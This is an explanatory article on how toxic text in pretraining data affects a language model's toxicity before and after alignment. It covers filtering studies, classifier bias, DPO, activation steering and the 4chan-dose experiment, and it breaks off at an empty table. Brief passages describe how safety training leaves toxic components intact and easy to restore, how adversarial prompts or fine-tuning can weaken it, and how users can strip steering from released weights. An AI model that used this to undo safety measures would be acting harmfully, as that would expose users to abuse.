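# Does toxic text in pretraining make language models easier or harder to make safe?

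## What is toxic text, and what does it mean to make a model safe from it?

Toxic text is writing that insults, threatens or demeans, including slurs, personal abuse, hatred of a group and plain rudeness. It makes up a small share of the public web, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous quantities of web text. Many developers therefore delete toxic documents before training starts. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes this toxicity filtering as a usual step in preparing data, after the removal of low-quality and duplicate pages. It also reports that a filtered model tends to write less toxic text but to recognise it less well. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model trained on some toxic text might behave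 better by the end of its training than one trained without it. The answer depends on how developers train a model, how researchers measure toxicity, and what they mean by "safe".

### How a model learns from web text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer collects a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one open model. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a short stage that let it handle longer documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer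 or with more questions in the same style.

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a forum post ends in an insult. If the model gave that insult a probability of 0.2, the loss on the token is about 1.6. If it gave a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. Training therefore raises the probability of insults in the kinds of settings where people write them. The loss depends only on what people wrote, not on whether they should have written it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same point about characters in *The Persona Selection Model*, arguing that predicting how a forum thread continues requires simulating its participants, including their goals, styles and personalities. Since some participants are abusive, the model has to simulate abusive people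 too.

A language model can learn to produce toxic text even when only a small share of its training data is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive forums. In an open replica of the same collection, the share was 2.1%. When they generated 100 passages from GPT-2 without a prompt, the most toxic passage had an expected score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then gave the model harmless sentence openings and generated 25 continuations of each. At least one continuation was toxic for 48% of the openings, and for 50% with the much larger GPT-3. An ordinary user would have seen toxic text far less often, because these rates reflect the worst of 25 attempts and many of the openings came from sentences with toxic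 endings, which the researchers had deliberately oversampled.

### How researchers score toxicity

Nobody can read billions of documents, so in practice toxicity means a score that a program called a classifier assigns to text. Much of this research relies on Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and gives separate scores for attributes such as threats, insults and identity attacks. Researchers then choose a threshold. Gehman and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic, while other groups have used 0.7, and the same model appears less toxic at the higher threshold.

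Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, rejects that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real collection is. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right on that even split, nine texts with that score are toxic for every one that is harmless. In a collection where only 2% of documents are toxic and nothing else has changed, the odds fall from 9 to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of roughly 16%. About five in six documents with that score would then be harmless. Hand checks were more favourable to the tool. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and agreed with it on 88% of comparisons,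 though agreement was only 80% on text written by GPT-2. The score is useful for ranking texts but is a poor guide to how many documents in a collection are toxic.

The tool also makes systematic errors. Hartmann and colleagues report that an early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and that one insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing each change, and when another group rescored an existing test set with a later version, the number of toxic prompts in it fell by 49%. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers from different years. If researchers use the same tool to filter the training data and to test the finished model, the model can learn abuse that the tool missed in the data, and the test can then miss the same abuse in the model's output. Researchers will also be unable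 to repeat the older measurements after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, one of two test sets that recur in this research. It contains 100,000 openings of English web sentences, drawn in equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity. Researchers have a model continue each opening and score the results for toxicity. They often generate 25 continuations per opening and take the highest score, as *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) explains.

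Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to create *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half the statements are hateful and half are benign. Around 98.2% contain no slur or swearword, so a list of bad words is almost no help in telling the hateful ones from the rest.

### What developers do to a base model afterwards

Post-training makes a base model behave like an assistant. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example conversations with good answers. Another common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Both methods use much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. Many developers also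 use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. The order of DPO and reinforcement learning varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces OLMo 2, which went through DPO first, and Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning first.

For a prompt w with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|w) / π₀(y₊|w)] − β log [π(y₋|w) / π₀(y₋|w)] )

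π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how heavily the comparison counts. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. To reduce toxicity this way, a developer needs toxic answers to use as the rejected ones. For *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made 24,576 pairs for a version of GPT-2, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of a Wikipedia sentence.

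Two other methods, prompting and steering, leave the weights unchanged. In prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the input, such as a request to stay respectful and avoid stereotypes. In steering, the developer alters the model's activations while it writes. These are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they modify: the weights in fine-tuning, the input in prompting, and the activations in steering. Unlike fine-tuning, steering is easy to switch off.

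### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers. In the version of GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues studied, the list has 1,024 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Moving in a particular direction in that space may correspond to a change in meaning, such as the text becoming more formal, more truthful or more toxic. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts work this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that some features correspond roughly to directions, from a strong version, that nearly all of them do. Steering against toxicity requires only the weak version, as long as toxicity is one of the features it covers.

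A linear probe is the standard way to look for such a direction. The researcher runs many texts labelled toxic or harmless through the model, records the activations, and fits a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a cut-off. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the difference between toxic and harmless text is easy to read from the model's activations. The probe's weights also give a direction. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation for harmless texts from the average for toxic ones.

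In a two-dimensional example, toxic texts might have an average activation of (5, 3) and harmless texts an average of (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the toxicity direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). The probe's reading for any point (x, y) is 0.8x + 0.6y. Toxic texts average 5.8 on this scale and harmless ones 0.8, so a sensible cut-off is halfway, at 3.3. Suppose the model's activation partway through a sentence is (4, 2), which gives a reading of 4.4, on the toxic side. To steer the model, the developer subtracts three units of the direction, (2.4, 1.8), which changes the activation to (1.6, 0.2). The reading drops to 1.4, on the harmless side, and the model computes its next token from the new activation.

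Steering can also change concepts it wasn't meant to change. In the same example, suppose the second coordinate alone represents anger, which a model needs for writing an ordinary quarrel in a novel. Steering has cut it from 2 to 0.2. A concept along (−0.6, 0.8), at a right angle to toxicity, would have kept its reading of exactly −0.8. Real models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this crowding as a central challenge for steering. Entanglement is how much one concept's direction overlaps with the others.

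Lee and colleagues tried the procedure on GPT-2. Their probe, fitted to 561,808 labelled comments, was right 94% of the time on comments they had held back. An accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the direction when it writes, so they also subtracted that direction during generation. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme output, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.6, so the model became slightly less fluent. DPO lowered toxicity to 0.208 with about the same loss of fluency.

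### Four meanings of "safe"

A researcher who reports that some choice of data made a model safer may be reporting any of four measurements.

The oldest measure is toxic generation by the base model. Researchers have the model continue prompts straight after pretraining and score the output for toxicity. This matters to anyone who builds on a base model, but the public rarely uses one.

Toxicity identification is the separate ability to tell hateful text from harmless text when asked, and content moderation depends on it. A model may be very good at this and still write abuse, and never writing abuse doesn't mean a model can recognize it. ToxiGen scores can be confusing because researchers use its statements both as items to classify and as prompts to continue. A higher score is good when the model is classifying the statements but bad when it is continuing them.

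The toxicity of a model's output after post-training is the measure closest to what users experience. It depends on both the base model and the method applied to it, so the same base model can score differently under prompting, fine-tuning, DPO and steering. Evaluations also need to test general ability, because a model that has been steered into producing gibberish will score as completely non-toxic.

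Safety can also mean that a model keeps behaving well under pressure. An attacker may write prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or adversarial prompts that the model complies with. A customer may also accidentally weaken the safety training by fine-tuning the model on something as harmless as school mathematics. A model that behaves well in normal use may still fail in either case. Lee and colleagues found that after DPO, every set of weights in GPT-2 was still almost identical to the original, and the components that promote toxic words were all still in place. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could easily bring the toxic output back.

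One change to the training data can push these measurements in opposite directions. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes a trade-off between identifying toxic text well and generating less of it. Li and colleagues added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and their model was more toxic before steering, but less toxic after it, than a model trained without the posts. Whether the posts seem harmful or useful therefore depends on whether the model is tested before or after steering. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of toxic data arises in this way, from correct measurements of different things.

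## What does removing toxic text do to a model before any alignment?

Deleting toxic text from the pretraining data makes a base model write less of it. The model also tends to become slightly worse at recognising toxicity and at unrelated tasks, and its performance drops most on text by and about minority groups. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from models much smaller than today's.

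### The trade-off in numbers

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used text from two public collections, C4, a cleaned snapshot of the web from 2019, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as web pages, books, scientific papers and code. For some models, they varied the age or sources of the text. To vary toxicity, they scored the documents with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also built an inverse filter for C4, which deletes the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

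The researchers measured toxic generation straight after pretraining by having the models continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts and complete sentence templates about gender, race and religion. For toxicity identification, they first fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from one of three datasets, ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames (which covers implied stereotypes) or DynaHate (hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers), then tested it on held-back examples. The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 50. Every model received the same fine-tuning, so any remaining gap between them came from pretraining.

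The C4 results below are changes from the model trained on the whole collection. The identification and generation figures are averages of the percentage changes on the separate tests.

| Documents deleted | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7 points |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2 points |
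| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7 points |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2 points |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0 points |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7 points |

The strictest filter cut the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 41.8% to 19.8%. It also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, with scores falling slightly on ToxiGen, from 91.1 to 90.2, and more sharply on the last round of DynaHate, from 84.2 to 75.6. Moderate filtering offered a much better tradeoff, since the 0.7 threshold reduced toxic generation by almost a quarter and identification by 1.6%. A list of banned words was less efficient, because it deleted 21% of C4, 1.5 times as much as the 0.7 threshold, for about the same result.

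The trade-off on the Pile was in the same direction but milder. Filtering at the 0.3 threshold kept 60% of the text and lowered toxic generation by 31.1% and toxicity identification by 2.7%.

The inverse filter produced the best toxicity identification scores on all four test sets and the best average on question answering, but also the most toxic output. The researchers therefore advised developers to prioritize toxicity identification during pretraining and reduce toxic generation later by other methods. This advice depends on those methods working as well on a model trained on more toxic text, which the experiments did not test.

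Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the researchers trained each model only once. The paper also lists two sets of scores for what should be the same unfiltered C4 model, with 91.2 on Social Bias Frames in one and 93.1 in the other, although the averages over the four identification tests are almost equal. A change of half a percent in the table therefore means little. The halving of toxic generation is far too large to be noise.

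### How much of the cost comes from having less data?

A toxicity filter also shrinks the dataset, so a model might do worse simply because it has less text to learn from. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* raises this possibility for the drop in question-answering performance. All the models trained for the same 88,064 steps, or roughly 185 billion tokens, so filtering reduced the variety of the text but not the length of training. A model trained on a random 61% of C4 would have separated the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of shrinking the dataset, but the researchers did not train one.

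Their other results suggest that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount. Question answering improved when the inverse filter deleted 8% of C4, but got worse when the 0.9 threshold deleted 5%. Removing all code and mathematics, which made up 19% of the Pile, lowered question answering by only 0.1 points, while removing the books, which made up 7%, lowered it by 2.7 points. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile, but they were also long, well edited and varied in subject, and any of those qualities could explain the loss. It is also hard to attribute the toxicity filter's effect to toxicity alone. Documents with high toxicity scores in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the average, so each deletion also removed a good deal of harmless prose.

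Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that offensive text in the benchmark did not explain why their filtered model scored worse (*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, 2021). They compared two small models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered with a blocklist. Words from the blocklist appeared in 2.3% of the test examples in a standard language-modelling benchmark. The filtered model's perplexity was 10% higher on the full benchmark, and still 10% higher after the researchers removed those examples.

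*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that the content of the deleted text matters. The DeepMind team trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting every document with a toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic test documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. This means the filtered model gave the correct next token about 84% as much probability as the unfiltered model did on the least toxic documents (e^−0.17), and about 41% as much on the most toxic (e^−0.9). There is no obvious reason why a shortage of data alone would raise loss five times as much on toxic text. The filtered model also became worse at predicting C4 as a whole, performing about as well as an unfiltered model less than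 a third of its size.

Welbl and colleagues also tested how well the models could identify toxic text without retraining them in full. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's activations, much like the probes described earlier. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter. That drop is modest given that the filter removed 78% of the training documents, so even the most heavily filtered model had learned most of what the classifier needed to tell toxic text from harmless text.

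The thresholds in these two studies are not comparable. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 at a threshold of 0.2 and kept 85% of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* used 0.3, which should remove less text, but kept only 61%. Part of the reason is that the second study used a version of C4 that still contained the pages C4's creators had originally deleted using a list of bad words. Changes to Perspective API between the two studies may explain some of the remaining difference. A developer who copies a threshold from a paper may therefore delete far more or far less text than the paper reports.

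### Why quality filters can make a model more toxic

Developers usually filter web text for quality as well, which can make a model generate more toxic text, even though one might expect it to remove abuse along with spam. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested a classifier that Google had built for its own models, which scores how closely a document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Deleting the 27% of C4 that resembled them least raised toxic generation by 11.1%, while improving toxicity identification by 1.2% and question answering by 1.2 points.

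This is probably partly because such classifiers give good prose high scores, and toxic text can be well written. The books in the Pile scored high on both quality and profanity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) measured the same problem on recent web pages, using sentences that named a person. A quality classifier modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all the sentences but 69% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. Filtering therefore raised the share of flagged sentences by about a quarter (69 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.25).

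This cannot be the full explanation, because deleting the highest-quality text instead also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 11% increase shrinks to about 6% when measured against the other published set of scores for the unfiltered model. No version of the quality filter lowered toxic generation.

### Whose language the filters remove

Toxicity filters depend on classifiers, which make more mistakes about some people's language than about others'. Welbl and colleagues tested for the effects of this using Wikipedia sentences about actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most on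 that text.

Dialect showed the same pattern. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53), which makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents, than on tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. When the team used the tweets as prompts, automatic scores suggested that the filtered model's replies to African-American English were more toxic. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both dialects, so at least some of that difference came from the scoring tool.

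Such errors matter more as the model improves. Human raters agreed that filtering had made the output less toxic overall, but they judged most of the strictly filtered model's remaining high-scoring passages to be harmless. About 30% of its passages with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until those scores fell might mainly teach the model to avoid a subject.

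Average loss may not show this kind of damage. Suppose a developer screens a model's output and rejects 99 of every 100 texts that mention female actors. Welbl and colleagues proved that screening can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where ε is the lowest rate at which the screen accepts any text and n is the text's length in tokens. With ε = 0.01 and texts of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.046, so the loss would barely change even though the model would have almost stopped writing about female actors.

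*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar harm when GPT-2 was made less toxic after pretraining. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier raised its perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

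The explanation that Xu and colleagues give also applies to pretraining filters, although these experiments did not involve them. Crowdworkers who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments correctly labelled toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, so filtering with it removes ordinary conversation along with the hate.

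Ngo and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by looking at what a document argues. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan, and added each one to the opening of every document. If a language model assigned the slogan a high probability as a continuation, they marked the document for removal. Their colleagues then read a sample of the marked documents and judged 9% to be harmful and 83% to be harmless. Another 6% explained or opposed the views, as an encyclopedia article on the history of racism would. Fewer than 1% of the documents the method proposed to keep were harmful, so it did help identify harmful text. Because it also marked so many harmless documents, Ngo and colleagues chose a cautious cut-off, and the final collection was only 3.7% smaller than the original. Models trained on it were less toxic than models trained on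 the original collection, and better at standard language tasks than models trained on text filtered with the blocklist alone.

Most filters remove a larger share of the mentions of women than of men, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier. They applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. A widely used list of bad words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13% and 0.11%, a negligible difference. The occupation that word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often for Western women was pornographic actor, which suggests that much of the gap came from deleting sexual content. Removing hate speech doesn't require deleting sexual content, so that part of the gap is avoidable.

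### What developers filter

Technical reports often use the word "safety" for filters with different targets. A filter for sexual content may leave racist abuse in place, and a filter for personal data removes things like phone numbers and addresses whether or not the surrounding text is toxic. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, point out that lists of blocked web addresses, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models, remove pornography but do not directly address other kinds of toxic text. Google's Gopher model relied on SafeSearch, which also mainly catches pornography. These filters can still affect the groups discussed above, because blocking pornography also removes some LGBTQ+ and African-American English text. Word lists can also flag harmless text. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that the word "bitch" always referred to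 a dog or another animal. They prefer to rewrite the worst passages instead of deleting them.

Meta chose not to filter toxic text aggressively from its pretraining data, according to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an earlier generation of models. It reasoned that the base model might then do better at later tasks, including hate speech detection, and that lighter filtering would reduce the risk of accidentally removing some demographic groups from the data. The research above supports both reasons. Meta also observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe in post-training, a claim that researchers later examined in controlled experiments.

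Llama 2's developers also reported that it did no better than other models on toxicity, and they speculated that the light filtering might be responsible. They warned that anyone deploying a base model would need further safeguards. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining collection and reviews what other developers disclosed, concludes that Meta appears to have done no toxicity filtering for Llama 2 and to have left the problem to later training.

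InternLM2's developers made the opposite choice. They blocked certain websites and words, then applied one classifier for pornography and another for toxicity. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) argues that toxic and pornographic text can hurt performance and make unsafe output more likely. The claim about performance fits poorly with the results in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, where filtering toxic text usually lowered performance, but the claim about unsafe output agrees with every experiment described here.

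More recent reports give less detail. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) mentions only "heuristic filtering for safety and quality", without defining safety or giving a threshold, although Cohere researchers had published their hand checks four years earlier. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters. It lists pretraining filters for personal data and "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual or graphic material, but no separate toxicity filter.

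Reflection AI describes its quality filtering in much more detail. The company started with about 101 trillion tokens of English web text and kept 6.7 trillion after removing duplicates, applying simple rules and using a quality classifier. The classifier removed 55% of the text that reached it, a larger share than any toxicity filter in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed. If it behaves like the older quality classifiers, it may have raised the share of toxic text in what remained. But Reflection trained its own classifier, which may behave differently, and its report gives no toxicity figures for the data before and after filtering.

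Reflection's report is still more informative than many. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had generally become less open about their filters. The reports for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harmful content. Outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether the developer removed toxic text, kept it on purpose as Meta did, or never measured it.

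## Do models pretrained on toxic text end up less toxic after alignment?

In the only controlled experiment that tests this directly, small models pretrained with about 10% toxic text started out more toxic than models pretrained without it, but ended up less toxic after every alignment method tested. The gap was large after preference training and small after supervised fine-tuning. Steering produced some of the largest gaps, but the advantage shrinks in comparisons between models that steering damaged equally.

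Li and colleagues presented the experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They built partly on Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO teaches GPT-2 to avoid its toxic components but leaves them in place. Li's team reasoned that if later training can't remove what a model has learned about toxicity, developers might do better to strengthen that knowledge from the start.

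### Six doses of 4chan

Li and colleagues mixed harmless text from C4, the cleaned web snapshot used in the filtering experiments, with toxic text from a dataset of 4chan posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes the 4chan dataset as a scrape of 4 million discussions from /pol/, a board notorious for racist, sexist and obscene remarks. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, so the total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each percentage, with different random seeds.

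This design avoids a weakness of the filtering experiments, which removed a good deal of harmless prose along with the toxic documents. The stated percentages are approximate, though. The largest addition was 5.6 billion tokens, equal to 28% of the C4 text or 22% of the whole mixture.

Li and colleagues trained small models, but their exact size is unclear. They call the models Olmo-1B, after an open model with about a billion parameters. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes that model as having 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and being trained on 2 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues describe theirs as having 24 layers and a width of 1,024. A standard transformer of that shape has about 350 million parameters, so either the description is wrong or the models were about a third of the stated size. They were also trained on only about 1% as much text as the official version.

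The models also had little general knowledge. Li and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, the scores were 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% at the 20% dose and 31.4% at the 25% dose. The toxic text therefore did no visible harm to general ability, though models scoring this close to chance had little ability to lose.

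To measure toxicity, the researchers sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, had the models continue them, and scored the output with Perspective API. They report the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic.

### How the steering worked

The main results rely on a steering method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make a model's answers more truthful. The method acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer has 384 heads, and each outputs a short list of numbers.

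The researcher first fits a probe to every head, using labelled texts, and ranks the heads by how accurate their probes are on texts held back from the fitting. Only the best heads are worth steering, since changing the others would disturb the model for little benefit. While the model writes, the researcher changes the output of each chosen head at every token:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

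Here θ is a vector of length 1 that points away from toxicity, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. The researcher sets α, the steering strength. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads, with α at 4 for weak steering, 8 for medium and 12 for strong.

Because σ is measured separately in each model, the same strength can shift two models by different amounts. If a head's outputs have a spread of 0.5 in one model and 0.8 in another, a strength of 4 shifts the first by 2 and the second by 3.2. A model trained on both ordinary web pages and 4chan could easily have the wider spread along a toxicity direction, but Li and colleagues don't report the values.

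Li and colleagues also measured how much each intervention damaged a model's general ability. They used cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, on a sample of OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's training data. If an intervention disrupts more than toxicity, the model predicts this ordinary text less well and its loss rises.

Loss on ordinary text is an incomplete measure of damage because it doesn't measure the quality of the model's replies to toxic prompts. The researchers in the original work on truthfulness also scored whether answers were informative, since a model can avoid all falsehoods by always answering "I have no comment", but the toxicity experiment had no equivalent check.

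### The main results

The table compares the clean models, trained only on C4, with those whose training data included 10% 4chan text. The first two figures in each group are toxicity scores, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
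| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, the 4chan text made the output more toxic on both tests, as expected from the filtering experiments. With every intervention, the toxic-trained model's output was less toxic than the clean model's. The contrast was most striking with weak steering, which cut the toxic-trained model's ToxiGen score by two thirds, from 49.50 to 16.25, but the clean model's by only an eighth, from 41.40 to 36.30. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03.

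The simplest intervention was to prompt the models to produce output that was "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". The prompt had almost no effect on the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score, but it cut the toxic-trained model's score by nearly half. Both models had a loss of 2.62 with the prompt, so the difference cannot be explained by greater damage to one model's language modeling.

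These were base models with no training in following instructions, so the prompt probably worked as a clue about what kind of text would follow. Discussions on 4chan rarely open with a paragraph about inclusivity, so a model that has learned two very different styles might stop imitating 4chan when the prompt contains one, which would bring its toxicity back down to the clean model's level. But the toxic-trained model fell below that level on both tests, and a switch of style alone doesn't explain the extra drop.

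Prompting and steering only help while they are in use. Without them, the model trained on toxic text scores almost 50% higher for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts than the one trained on clean text. A company that serves a model from its own computers can keep steering on, but a developer who releases the weights can't stop users from removing it.

### Comparing models at equal damage

The rows for medium and strong steering are harder to interpret because the same strength damaged the toxic-trained model much more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Its ToxiGen score of 2.63 is very low, but the model also gave the correct next token only about 54% as much probability as before steering (e^−0.61).

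*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) shows that unequal effects of this kind are normal. Steering that is too weak fails to produce the target concept, and steering that is too strong overshoots. The useful range in between varies with the concept, prompt, steering method and model, so comparing two models at the same strength can mean comparing one in its useful range with another outside it.

It is fairer to compare the models at the same loss. The clean model with strong steering scores 13.33 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.88, while the toxic-trained model with medium steering scores 14.28 at 2.85. At about that loss, the toxic-trained model no longer has an advantage. The table below extends the comparison with estimates interpolated linearly between the published results.

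| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On ToxiGen, the model trained on toxic text is less than half as toxic as the clean one at each level of damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is less toxic by under 4 points with gentle steering, and the difference shrinks to almost nothing as steering gets stronger.

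Results on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts may differ because of how Li and colleagues found the steering directions. They fitted their attention-head probes to 8,960 labelled ToxiGen statements. If they steered with the same probes, the directions would suit ToxiGen best, and any improvement in the probes would show up most clearly there. They don't say whether they kept the probe texts out of the 3,000 test prompts. RealToxicityPrompts is therefore the better guide to how steering would work on unfamiliar text, and the benefit of toxic pretraining on that test was modest.

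### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers rely on further training to change a model's behaviour, so the results for supervised fine-tuning and DPO matter more in practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general collections of instructions, questions and code. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. They report toxicity for five of the six doses:

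| 4chan dose | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RTP | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
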